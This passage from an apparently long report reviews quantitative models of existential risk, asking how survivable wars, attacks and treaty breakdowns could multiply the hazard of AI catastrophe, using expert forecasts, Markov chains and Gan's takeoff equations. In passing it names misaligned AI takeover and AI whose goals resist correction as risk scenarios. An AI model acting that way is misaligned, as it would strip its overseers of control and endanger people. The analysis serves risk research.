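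*Timed hazard networks* (2023) uses the same number of parameters but adds the effects instead of multiplying them. With a calm hazard of 0.01, the war adds 0.03 and the cyberattack adds 0.01, for a total of 0.05 instead of 0.08. Over 20 years in that state, the risk would be 63 percent under the additive rule and 80 percent under the multiplicative one, although both rules give the same hazard when only one shock occurs. The additive version cannot represent protective responses because its effects can only raise the hazard.

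A model of existential risk needs more parameters than a model of cancer, because each route needs both a survivable shock and a terminal event, and the effects of shocks can fade. The pairwise form requires 2n² + 2n parameters for n routes: n shock rates, n calm hazards, n recovery rates, n(n − 1) multipliers between different kinds of shock, and n² multipliers from shocks to terminal hazards. That is 24 parameters for three routes and 60 for five. A full model would need 48 for three routes and 320 for five.

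Even data from thousands of tumours are not enough to estimate every parameter precisely. *Quantifying uncertainty of predictions from cancer progression models* (Hu, Pfahler and colleagues, 2026) calculated the whole range of plausible parameter values for lung and colon cancer, where earlier work had used only the best-fitting set. Most parameters and predictions varied little across the range, but a few varied much more, and the best-fitting set did not show which ones. The range matters even more for a model of global risk, because there is only one history to fit it to.

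### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling the inputs of the war example one at a time. With the original values, the AI risk is 6.2 percent over 5 years, 27.7 percent over 20 and 58.7 percent over 50. If wars had no effect on AI risk, these figures would be 4.9, 18.1 and 39.3 percent.

| Input and its two values | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
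| Calm hazard: 0.005 or 0.02 | 3.2% to 12.0% | 15.2% to 46.6% | 36.5% to 81.5% |
| Hazard multiplier: 2 or 8 | 5.3% to 7.8% | 21.7% to 36.8% | 47.2% to 72.0% |
| Shock rate: 0.025 or 0.1 | 5.6% to 7.4% | 23.5% to 33.8% | 51.1% to 67.6% |
| Average recovery time: 5 or 20 years | 6.1% to 6.3% | 25.1% to 29.8% | 52.9% to 64.1% |

Among the inputs that describe shocks, the multiplier matters most over all three periods, partly because halving it from 4 to 2 removes two thirds of the extra hazard. If we instead halve and double the extra hazard itself, the 20-year range is 23.3 to 34.8 percent, only slightly wider than the range for the shock rate.

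Recovery time hardly affects the risk over 5 years, because few wars have happened by then and fewer have had time to fade. Over 50 years it changes the risk by 11 percentage points, about two thirds as much as the shock rate does. Planners can therefore neglect recovery time when looking only a few years ahead, but they need it to estimate the risk over a century.

The calm hazard matters more than any of them, and experts disagree about it by far more than a factor of two. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, domain experts worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. A sceptical group, mainly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12 percent. Those probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards that differ by a factor of about 186. The extra hazard after a war is the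 calm hazard × (the multiplier − 1), so two people who agree on the multiplier could still disagree widely about how much risk wars add.

### Averaging over uncertain rates

An analyst who is unsure of a rate should calculate the risk for each plausible value and then average the risks, because averaging the rates first gives the wrong answer. For example, one estimate of the chance of great-power war puts 35 percent weight on the historical rate of 2 percent a year and 65 percent on a rate one fifth as high, in case nuclear weapons and trade have made such wars less likely. Over 77 years, the chance of war is 79 percent at the higher rate and 27 percent at the lower, for a weighted average of 45 percent. Averaging the rates first gives a little under 1 percent a year, which would put the chance of war at 52 percent.

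Average hazards overstated the risk in earlier examples for the same reason. But here the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, so we also learn about it as time passes. Seventy-seven years without a great-power war are about three and a half times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. The same estimate started with 65 percent credence in the higher rate, which those years of peace reduced to 35 percent.

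For recovery rates, by contrast, using the average understates the risk. In the 20-year example, a recovery rate of 0.5 a year gives a risk of 21.9 percent. If the damage from war is equally likely to be permanent or to fade at a rate of 1 a year, the average recovery rate is still 0.5, but the average risk is 26.6 percent. A small chance of permanent damage can therefore affect the risk more than the best estimate of the recovery rate does.

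Uncertain inputs may also be correlated. A hostile world, for example, might have both more wars and more harm per war. Suppose the shock rate and the extra hazard are each equally likely to be 50 percent above or below their central values. Over short periods, the interaction depends on their product, so its average is 25 percent higher if they are always high or low together than if they vary independently.

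### A model of great-power war

Expert judgement can supply some of these parameters, as it did for a 2022 quantitative model of great-power war. Its author spoke to about 20 experts and considered wars among the United States, China, India and Russia. The resulting estimates for the period to 2100 were about 35 percent for a serious direct war, about 10 percent for a war deadlier than the Second World War, and 0.1 to 1 percent for a war that causes extinction. The overall chance of an existential disaster from great-power war was estimated at 1 to 2 percent.

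A 35 percent chance over 78 years means a cumulative hazard of 0.431, or about 0.0055 a year. That is one such war every 180 years, compared with one every 50 years at the historical rate. In the century-long example with a 20-year average recovery, using the lower rate reduces the risk from AI from 17.7 to 12.3 percent. Under permanent calm the risk is 9.5 percent, so using the lower of these two defensible shock rates removes about two thirds of the risk that wars add.

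Other estimates differ about as much. The same author's later estimate, the 45 percent given above, corresponds to a hazard of 0.0078 a year. Five forecasters who discussed it settled on 23.5 percent, or 0.0035 a year. 80,000 Hours' estimate of a one-in-three chance before 2050 implies roughly 0.015 a year.

The 2022 model sorts the dangers into three kinds of pathway. Tension between great powers can raise other risks without any fighting, a war can itself destroy civilisation, and a war can leave the survivors more exposed to a later disaster.

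Tension can also reduce risk, so it is uncertain whether its overall effect is to raise or lower it. Rival countries tend to adopt different policies, so they are less likely to make the same mistake at once. The COVID-19 pandemic might have been worse if every country had followed a policy like the United States'. Governments also invest in defences when tension is high, and some of these protect against accidents as well as attacks. The modeller was too unsure of these effects to put numbers on them and left tension out of the calculation.

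More than 99 percent of the calculated risk comes from new weapons. The modeller thought it more likely than not that states would develop weapons with transformative effects. He or she estimated the chance that someone then uses them at 5 to 30 percent without a great-power war and 30 to 70 percent with one. The estimated chance that their use causes an existential catastrophe was 0.1 to 15 percent without a war and 0.5 to 25 percent with one.

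These ranges imply something close to a hazard multiplier. At their midpoints, a war makes a catastrophe from new weapons nearly five times as likely. At their geometric midpoints, which suit ranges this wide, it makes one about 11 times as likely. Both figures are ratios of probabilities for the whole period to 2100 and include catastrophes from weapons used during the war, so neither is the multiplier for a world that has survived a war.

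The midpoints also suggest that war may account for only part of the total risk. Combined with a 50 percent chance that the weapons are developed and a 35 percent chance of war, they give a total risk of about 1.5 percent, in line with the published range. War adds only about 0.9 percentage points of that total, and the rest would remain even in peacetime.

The modeller put the chance of a second disaster after a war at only about 1 in 10,000, even assuming a war occurs. This estimate covers only the case where the war kills nearly everyone and the second disaster kills the survivors, so it need not contradict the three-state model. The modeller considered such a war unlikely, expected recovery to be fairly quick, and noted that the background rate of disasters on that scale is very low. A war that kills far fewer people could still ruin cooperation on AI for 20 years, but that effect would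 count as tension, which the calculation leaves out.

Several academics the modeller consulted strongly disliked the approach. They objected, among other things, that it omits rogue states and feedback, such as new weapons making governments more hostile. The modeller accepted much of this criticism and expected some of the probabilities to change tenfold with further research.

### Forecasts of precursor events

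Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, published estimates in 2024 for a wider range of shocks. Seven members estimated how likely each was to kill more than a million people in a single year within the following ten years. The last column of the table shows these probabilities converted to constant rates.

| Event | Chance in ten years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 23% | 0.026 |
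| Natural pandemic | 22% | 0.025 |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 0.024 |
| Third world war | 12% | 0.013 |
| AI | 10% | 0.011 |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 0.0022 |

These rates can't be used directly in a multi-state model, because one event can count under more than one category. If a country used an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war, that event would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The chance of at least one event in the war or AI categories could therefore range from 23 percent, if every AI disaster also counts as a war, to 33 percent, if none does.

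The forecasters noticed this problem. One was unsure whether to count a war caused by AI under AI, and thought war was likely largely because of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Another comment was that a takeover by misaligned AI might be hard to classify. Their individual estimates for AI ranged from 1 to 40 percent, and some of that spread may reflect different ideas of what to count under AI.

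In one comment, a forecaster came close to estimating an interaction. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40 percent, and the chance of a war above the threshold at about 60 percent if superintelligence arrives and 25 percent if it does not. Converting the two war probabilities to hazards gives a ratio of about 3.2. The hazard would have to rise by more than that after superintelligence arrived, because part of the decade would pass before it existed. But these numbers are one person's guess, and the forecaster wrote "idk" next to the 25 percent.

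A threshold of a million deaths a year suits a forecast of death tolls better than a model of how disasters affect each other. The forecasters estimated that the war in Ukraine had killed about 200,000 people in two years, well below the threshold, yet it reportedly hampered work on the Biological Weapons Convention. They did not estimate catastrophes with several causes, though they said these would be worth forecasting.

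The share of survey respondents who expect a shock is easy to misread as the shock's rate. According to Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III*, 40 percent of respondents to a survey by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share who expected a war, not an estimate of its probability, since the other 60 percent might have thought war nearly as likely or nearly impossible.

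### Which hazards affect which

Before estimating multipliers, a modeller has to decide which ones can safely be set to 1. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN's disaster-reduction office with the International Science Council, surveyed specialists about this, asking them to pick from a standard list of 302 hazards those that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. The analysis used 254 responses and excluded any hazard that fewer than five people assessed.

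All 26 people who assessed international armed conflict said it could escalate. It was among the ten hazards with the highest agreement, along with deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons and disruption of infrastructure. Opinions on flash floods were almost evenly split, 38 to 39. AI was not on the original list, but respondents named it and climate change as missing drivers. Stauffer and colleagues say AI could make other hazards worse, from armed conflict to engineered pandemics. They also identify the loss of trust and cooperation as a main way disasters escalate.

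Unanimity about armed conflict doesn't show how likely escalation is, since a respondent who gave escalation a one-in-a-thousand chance could have answered the same way as one who thought it nearly certain. The briefing's diagram of interactions covers twelve hazards and drivers, with 132 possible multipliers between them. The diagram can help a modeller choose which multipliers to include, but it doesn't give their values.

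An older study, *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2015), did turn expert opinions into rates. It modelled 50 risks, from cyberattacks to failures of global governance. More than 1,000 experts had scored the likelihood of each risk for the World Economic Forum and picked out pairs that influence each other. In the model, an inactive risk can become active on its own or because a connected risk is active, and an active risk can become inactive again.

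Szymanski and colleagues had too many risks and influences to estimate a separate parameter for each, so they took the differences between risks from expert scores and fitted only three parameters, one each for spontaneous onset, influence and persistence. They fitted these to a monthly record of which risks were active from 2000 to 2012, compiled from news reports and other sources. The model with influence fitted significantly better than one without it. It had an average of 13.8 risks active at a time, compared with 10.8 when the risks were unconnected.

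The improvement is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. The rival model had no connections, so a shared cause such as a worldwide recession could have produced some of the apparent influence. The connected model also treats each connection as running both ways, whereas war may well affect AI safety more than AI incidents affect war.

In the study, the experts' average scores were a good guide to how often each risk would occur over ten years, but they did not separate spontaneous occurrences from those triggered by another risk. An expert's estimate for AI catastrophe probably combines the two as well, so a modeller who uses it as the hazard for the calm state and then adds the effect of wars will count part of that effect twice.

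### Recent conditional estimates

Experts are less often asked directly how one event changes the risk of another, and the clearest recent examples concern biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, a hazard multiplier of 5.

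Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher figure then applied, unless safeguards had also improved.

The median expert in the study expected a risk of 1.25 percent a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They expected better protection of AI models against misuse, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, to lower this to 0.4 percent, removing about nine tenths of the rise. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar multiplier by combining case studies, expert opinion and historical comparisons. If AI gave more science graduates the ability to make such viruses and plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15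 to 1.0 percent.

Both multipliers describe the effect of a new capability, which is more like a trend than a shock. These estimates contain no recovery rate because a capability does not fade the way the aftermath of a war may.

Forecasters have also linked nearer-term events to human extinction. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled forecasters to find events that would help forecast extinction from AI by 2100. Metaculus then invited the public to forecast four pairs of questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), each combining extinction with one of those events.

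Such pairs of forecasts measure how informative an event is, but an informative event may not cause anything, as in the earlier example with a hidden cause. Someone who used the ratio of the two forecasts as a hazard multiplier might expect preventing the event to help when it would not.

### The estimates that are missing

None of these forecasts and surveys estimates how much a survivable war would multiply the hazard of losing control of AI, or how much a survivable AI incident would multiply the hazard of a terminal war. None estimates a recovery rate for either kind of shock. They also lack estimates of how often a frightening event would lead to lasting precautions, which may determine whether shocks raise or lower the hazard overall. The 10 percent forecast for AI disasters is the closest to a rate of AI shocks, but it excludes incidents that kill few people and still change how governments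 behave.

Experts could make first guesses at the missing numbers if asked about fixed periods. They might, for example, put the risk of losing control of AI at 2 percent for the five years after a particular war, 1 percent for the five years that begin a decade after it, and 0.5 percent for any five years if governments had averted the war. Asking about an averted war, with everything else unchanged, separates the risk the war causes from existing risk that the war is only evidence of.

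The cumulative hazards are 0.0202, 0.0101 and 0.0050, so the war adds 0.0152 at first and 0.0050 a decade later, about a third as much. If the chance of still being in the raised-hazard state falls at a constant rate, that rate is about 0.11 a year, and recovery takes nine years on average. The first five-year figure alone would give a multiplier of 4, but correcting for the worlds that recover within those five years raises it to about 4.9.

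## Published models of existential risk and AI catastrophe

The models described here include hazards that grow as AI improves, civilisations that collapse and rebuild, and companies that race one another. But a war or an act of misuse doesn't change the hazard of losing control of AI in any of them. Without estimates of how much a survivable war would raise that hazard, a modeller who wants to include the effect has to assume a value.

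### Ord's estimates as a Markov chain

Ismam turned the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice* into a continuous-time Markov chain, the same kind of model as the three-state one. Ord had estimated the probability that each of 11 risks would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, including one in a million for asteroid or comet impacts and one in ten for AI that does not share human goals. In the chain, the world stays in one state until an existential catastrophe happens, then moves permanently to the absorbing state for the risk that caused it.

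To convert a probability into a hazard rate, Ismam had to choose how the rate changes over the century. Most rates are constant, but the hazard of nuclear war peaks around 2050 at twice its baseline, and the hazard from climate change doubles every ten years. Ismam offers these schedules as a demonstration, not as serious recommendations.

The published table misstates the growth of the AI hazard, which it says doubles every five years from a starting value of 0.00000714 a year. That would give a cumulative hazard of 54 over the century, making catastrophe practically certain. Doubling every ten years from the same starting value gives Ord's 10 percent and fits the published results. The AI hazard then reaches about 0.0073 a year at the end of the century, and half of its cumulative hazard falls in the last ten years. Someone who accepts Ord's 10 percent but expects the dangerous period to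 come in the next decade would need a very different curve.

The cumulative hazards of all 11 risks add up to 0.197, which gives a total risk over the century of 17.8 percent. This is below the plain sum of Ord's probabilities, 19.0 percent, so the model is subadditive. A model with only one non-terminal state has to be, because the risks can compete to come first but none can make another more likely. The total therefore always equals the total for independent risks. Different schedules change which catastrophe is likely to come first, but not the total.

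Ord gave nuclear war a probability of 0.001. In the model, its chance of being the first existential catastrophe is slightly lower, at 0.00095, because another may happen before it. Removing nuclear war lowers the total probability of existential catastrophe by only 0.00082. The remaining 0.00013 is the chance that nuclear war would have come first but, without it, a different existential catastrophe happens later in the century. Climate change, taken separately, also has a probability of 0.001, but its chance of coming first is only 0.00088 because most of its hazard comes late.

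If wars also weakened AI safety, preventing them could lower total risk by more than the chance of a terminal war. Ismam suggests modeling such effects with "elevated states", which are not existential catastrophes themselves but make one more likely. In Ismam's example, 3°C of warming raises the likelihood of global conflict and nuclear war. Ismam provides a diagram but no calculation.

A rough calculation shows how much one elevated state, war, could add to the total risk. Suppose wars start at a rate of 0.0055 a year, as implied by a forecast of a 35 percent chance by 2100, and their effects last 20 years on average. If a war doubles the AI hazard, the total rises from 17.8 percent, the figure under independence, to 18.7 percent, which is still below the plain sum of the risks. If a war quadruples the AI hazard, the total is 20.2 percent, which exceeds the sum. The calculation uses Ord's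 10 percent as the AI risk in a world without wars, so it counts some of the effect of war twice.

Ismam considers every existential risk that came to mind to be memoryless. Ismam's best counterexample was that a long period of 3°C warming might raise other risks more than a brief one, but Ismam expected this effect to be very minor. Ismam seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. Ismam acknowledges that the same assumption is a known flaw in the health-sickness-death model, because patients who have been ill for a long time are more likely to die. The damage a war does to treaties and institutions may also depend on how long the war lasts.

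One commenter on the post raised the related objection that the way a problem ends, or the success of past social movements, might affect how people handle later risks. Another replied that a Markov chain can carry some memory if its states contain enough information, though this may require a continuous range of states and harder mathematics. As a simpler option, the second commenter suggested a few discrete states, such as an ongoing great-power war, which probably raises many risks, or a pandemic, which might raise biological risks while making some conflicts less likely.

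A further comment was that Ord's probabilities already include uncertainty about the true hazard rates, so converting each one to a single known rate overstates how quickly risk builds up in worlds that have survived so far. Ismam's chain does not lower its rates after a safe century. Its mean time to catastrophe is 194 years, assuming that the AI hazard stays at its peak from year 100 onwards.

### Collapse and recovery

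A set of three Markov chains for the long-term future focuses on disasters that humanity survives. Civilisation can be struggling to survive, preindustrial, industrial, or in a "time of perils", when it has technology that could destroy it but lives on only one planet. After that it may spread to several planets and finally to other stars. The two endings are extinction and the settlement of other star systems, and the modeller treats settlement as safety from existential risk. A collapse returns civilisation to an earlier stage, from which it may advance again.

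In the simplest chain, the probabilities are the same on every attempt. Suppose that each time of perils has a 50 percent chance of ending in settling the stars, a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction and a 40 percent chance of ending in collapse, and that civilisation recovers from 80 percent of collapses. The chance of eventually settling the stars is then 0.5/(1 − 0.4 × 0.8), or 73.5 percent. Just after a collapse it falls to 59 percent, because civilisation may not recover. If it does recover, it faces the same dangers as the first civilisation, so its chance returns to 73.5 percent.

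The second chain includes the number of past collapses in its state, so the probabilities can depend on that number while the chain keeps the Markov property. If every collapse halves the chance of recovering from the next one, the overall chance of success in the example falls to 68.8 percent, and the chance of success just after the first collapse falls to 47 percent. The modeller expects later attempts to be harder mainly because earlier civilisations will have used up coal, oil and phosphorus. But survivors might develop dangerous technology more cautiously, which could make an early second attempt safer than the first.

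The third chain also tracks technological progress, measured in years, and allows small setbacks. The modeller's example is an economic depression that sets progress back ten years during a time of perils. If the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2 percent, ten extra years add about 2 percent to the chance of collapse. If a collapse lowers the long-run chance of success by a fifth, the depression lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.4 percent. The depression does harm by exposing civilisation to the existing hazard for longer, without raising the hazard rate, so a model with only a hazard multiplier would miss this effect.

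In the second and third chains, one disaster can change the risk of later ones. But both are frameworks without fitted probabilities, and they describe disasters large enough to undo industrial civilisation or delay its progress. The modeller deliberately included little detail about AI. The count also treats a collapse caused by a pandemic the same as one caused by nuclear war, although they leave behind different resources, weapons and environmental damage.

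*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) uses a numerical model of collapse and recovery to simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years. It studies how long a civilisation remains technologically active, partly because this affects whether astronomers elsewhere could detect it. In each active year, technology grows by a fixed amount and resources shrink by a fixed amount. The civilisation collapses if its resources run out or if a random yearly hazard strikes. Only part of its technology survives, nothing grows for some decades, and it then restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

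A collapse can make another more likely because it leaves fewer resources, even though the random hazard rate stays the same. In the scenario "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian society faces a random hazard of 0.003 a year both before and after a collapse. It starts with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year, enough for 333 years. After a collapse, it is inactive for 40 years and restarts with 15 percent of the original stock, enough for 50 years. Every later restart begins with the same 15 percent, so further collapses do not lower the starting stock.

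Across the ten futures, civilisation is active about 38 to 100 percent of the time. The rate of resource use and the fraction of resources recovered after a collapse consistently matter most. This result depends on the model's design, in which one collapse makes another more likely only through its effect on resources. The parameter values come from reasoning about each scenario's politics and economy, not from historical data.

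Blanco and colleagues call the random events in their model existential, but civilisation always restarts after them, so the model has no terminal event. It also combines AI misalignment, conflict and environmental disaster in a single hazard rate, so it cannot represent a war raising the AI hazard.

### Gan's model of an AI takeoff

Models built for AI usually make the hazard depend on technological progress and leave out survivable shocks. A 2025 proposal would use Markov chains to model AI failure scenarios. Gan gives the most detailed hazard equations, distinguishing between a state hazard, which comes from having an AI system in use, and a step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger one.

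Gan's model covers a takeoff period defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. The period starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. A developer divides its computing power among research on stronger AI, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, total computing power doubles every six months, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

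Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate per month is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard before any protection, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is the speed of progress. Knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion and keeps protecting later systems. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard. At the usual 5 percent share, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts all later hazards to about 36 percent of what they would have been.

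Under this formula, slowing down can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on how well safety research works. If safety research produces nothing, a slower developer faces the same total step hazard but spends more months with each dangerous system. In one of Gan's scenarios, the government limits research on stronger AI to 7.7 percent of computing power, which stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. If safety research is useless, the limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In ten versions of the model where safety research works to varying degrees, the limit lowers the probability by 15 to 71 points.

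The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the developer moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster once it resumes. Even if nobody learns anything about safety, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer spends a year with a much more dangerous system. Gan warns that the benefit of the early pause could disappear if very fast progress is more dangerous per step than slow progress.

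Gan takes the overall level of danger from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. Gan assumes that state and step hazard each contribute half of this total, and that three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability range. Because progress accelerates, that half takes up about the last three months of the takeoff. The monthly hazard is 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff and 1.20 at the end. One month at the final rate would carry a 70 percent risk of catastrophe.

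Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the model matches another of the organisation's judgements, that strict government limits on risk would lower the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. The model represents those limits as an initial 12-month pause, during which safety research continues at its usual rate and computing power stops growing. The knowledge gained during the pause cuts the later cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the pause itself adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 gives a 40 percent risk.

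The model therefore reproduces the judgements it started from, and its results show what those judgements imply. For example, a limit on the monthly hazard may be incompatible with a limit on delay. Gan considers a maximum hazard of 0.0492 a month and a maximum delay of 12 months. If the productivity of safety research is less than 57 percent of its fitted value, no policy can satisfy both limits. If it is at least 69 percent, a developer can satisfy them by spending the first year entirely on safety research and then repeating the full-speed path with extra safety work. At 69 percent, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent.

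The 75 percent is near the high end of published estimates. Gan also cites Samotsvety's 25 percent for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The 75 percent is conditional on a full-speed takeoff and the other estimates are not, so they are not directly comparable. The calculation also ends when AI reaches the top of the capability range, on the assumption that the danger is then over. Any hazard remaining after that would add to the total.

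### Racing companies and rival countries

Two related papers from November 2026 apply the same hazard equation to several developers who share the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize. Each decides how much of its computing power it devotes to research on stronger AI. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three, but each counts only the danger to its own profits. Each company also improves its chance of winning the prize by arriving earlier.

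When the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule set the research share that maximised their joint profits, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent. The cumulative hazard is about 23 times as high under racing as under the common rule. If the hazard level is set so that racing carries a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent. If only one company slows to the common rule's pace, the other two partly slow down and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent.

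Developers affect each other strongly in this model, but only through speed. The functions h and k and the amount of safety research stay the same. The companies choose their research shares once, so no event in the model makes them start to race harder. A war could plausibly have that effect. A modeller could compare a calm world under the common rule with a post-war world without it, but would still need the transition rates between the two.

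*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries instead of the companies. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The total hazard is the sum of the hazards from the two countries' AI programmes. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if the first to finish ends the danger from both programmes, and 99 percent if the follower's programme remains dangerous until it also finishes.

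In Gan's model, caution by only one country can raise the global risk of catastrophe. When the model leaves out the follower, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the probability that the leader's programme causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. When the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader late in the takeoff, so the follower has time to catch up and two highly capable programmes run at once. A pause by both countries avoids this problem. If they pause for 12 months but continue safety research, the global risk is 27 percent.

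The breakdown of such an agreement is the closest that any of these models comes to a survivable shock that raises the AI hazard. Gan treats the agreement as a game in which each country can honour the pause or secretly advance. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Converted to cumulative hazards, the last figure is about 4.8 times the first. Gan chose the probabilities as inputs, however, so this ratio is weak evidence of the real effect of a failed agreement. The takeoff equations give a much larger contrast, with a risk of 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause that both countries honour and 80 percent for a race.

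A pause also becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows, because a country that cheats can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start of the agreement, but only 5.7 months after two years. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. A multi-state model that includes the end of a treaty should therefore let the rate of that transition rise with the treaty's age, as a semi-Markov model can. Gan does not calculate such a rate or include fighting between the countries.

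### A hazard that grows with the economy

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. They start with a short event tree: AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, it takes over the main decisions, and its goals are either wrong from the beginning or become wrong later and resist correction. If the four probabilities involved are p₁ to p₄, the risk is:

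p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the result is 18.75 percent. Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates of the separate steps, so they chose illustrative values for well-known people in the debate to match each person's overall estimate.

The more relevant part for hazard modelling comes after the takeover. They let the extinction hazard rise with consumption, because rapid growth may have side effects that an AI with fixed goals fails to correct. In one version, the hazard is a constant, ε, times the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows exponentially at rate g, the hazard increases by εg each year, and the cumulative hazard after T years is:

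H = εgT²/2

If ε is 0.001 and growth is 30 percent a year, the risk of extinction over a century is about 78 percent and the average survival time is 72 years. With 5 percent growth, those figures are about 22 percent and 177 years. The interaction term in the three-state model also grows with T² at first, so a steadily worsening trend can produce a curve much like that of a shock.

War appears in this model only as a possible result of growth. Growiec and Prettner list three kinds of side effect: events such as a global nuclear war or the release of a lethal bioweapon, gradual damage to human bodies through pollution or warming, and harm to human minds through the loss of purpose and social ties. All three contribute to one extinction hazard. A war that people survived would not change that hazard afterward. Growiec and Prettner also leave out accidents and misuse by people, which they say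 would add to the total risk.

One of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios contains a survivable shock. An AI that runs the whole economy stops working, and people have to rebuild technology they no longer understand, possibly amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner say that this may or may not be an existential threat, but they do not model the hazards that the survivors would face.

Their main result is how much risk society should accept. With a discount rate of 3 percent, AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year and fairly typical risk aversion, the limit is a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. (The text gives 0.0028 percent, but the table shows a probability of 0.0028.) With lower risk aversion, the limit rises to 45 percent. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on a value judgement, unlike the factual question of whether war raises AI risk.

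### Adding a war to Gan's equations

Gan's hazard equation can show more specifically how a war might affect AI risk. A war could raise h if armies gave AI systems control of weapons or if developers reduced their oversight of systems in use. It could raise k if developers skipped tests before training a stronger system. It could move computing power to research on stronger AI, which speeds up progress, or away from safety research, which slows the growth of S. It could also damage chip factories and slow both kinds of research.

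The table shows the risk, calculated with Gan's published functions, when a hypothetical war is added to the full-speed scenario. The war either lasts for the first six months of the takeoff or starts at month 12 and continues until the takeoff ends. Without a war, the risk is 75 percent.

| Effect while the war lasts | War in the first six months | War from month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both h and k double | 76.0% | 92.7% |
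| Safety research loses its computing power | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| Customers' computing power goes to research on stronger AI | 79.1% | 74.4% |

Doubling both hazards has little effect early on, when AI systems are still fairly safe, and a large effect near the end. A hazard multiplier represents this kind of change well, and the change lasts until the war ends.

The loss of safety research, by contrast, has a lasting effect. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, for instance because developers learn from systems already in use, so learning continues at half speed during the war. If the war fills the first six months, the developer falls behind in safety knowledge and never catches up to where it would have been. The hazard at every later level of capability is then about 30 percent higher than without the war, even though peace has returned and research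 is back to normal. A recovery rate fitted to the end of the fighting, or even to the return of normal budgets, would miss most of this damage. To represent it, a modeller has to include the stock of safety knowledge in the state of the world or treat the effect as permanent.

In this example, a race that begins late slightly lowers the risk, from 75 to 74.4 percent. The developer reaches each dangerous level with less safety knowledge, but this is slightly outweighed by finishing about a month and a half sooner, which reduces its exposure to state hazard. The result depends on Gan's assumptions that step hazard is proportional to speed and that the danger ends with the takeoff. If haste made each step more dangerous, k would also rise and the result could easily reverse.

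A war could even lower the AI risk substantially. If it stopped AI development and the growth of computing power for the first year while safety research continued as before, the risk would fall from 75 to 40 percent, because these are the same conditions as the pause Gan used to fit the model. A war that destroyed chip factories might come close to this, although it would probably disrupt safety research too.

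Misuse could enter the equations in similar ways. If criminals or a foreign government stole an AI system, they would become a second operator, and their state hazard would add to the developer's, as the two countries' hazards do in Gan's model of rival programmes. An attack using AI might instead lead the government to require more safety research, which would increase S and protect every later system. An expert asked for a single multiplier would have to combine all these effects. Two experts who agreed on each effect could still give different multipliers if they expected the war or the attack at different stages of AI development.

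## What records of crises, wars and cyberattacks show

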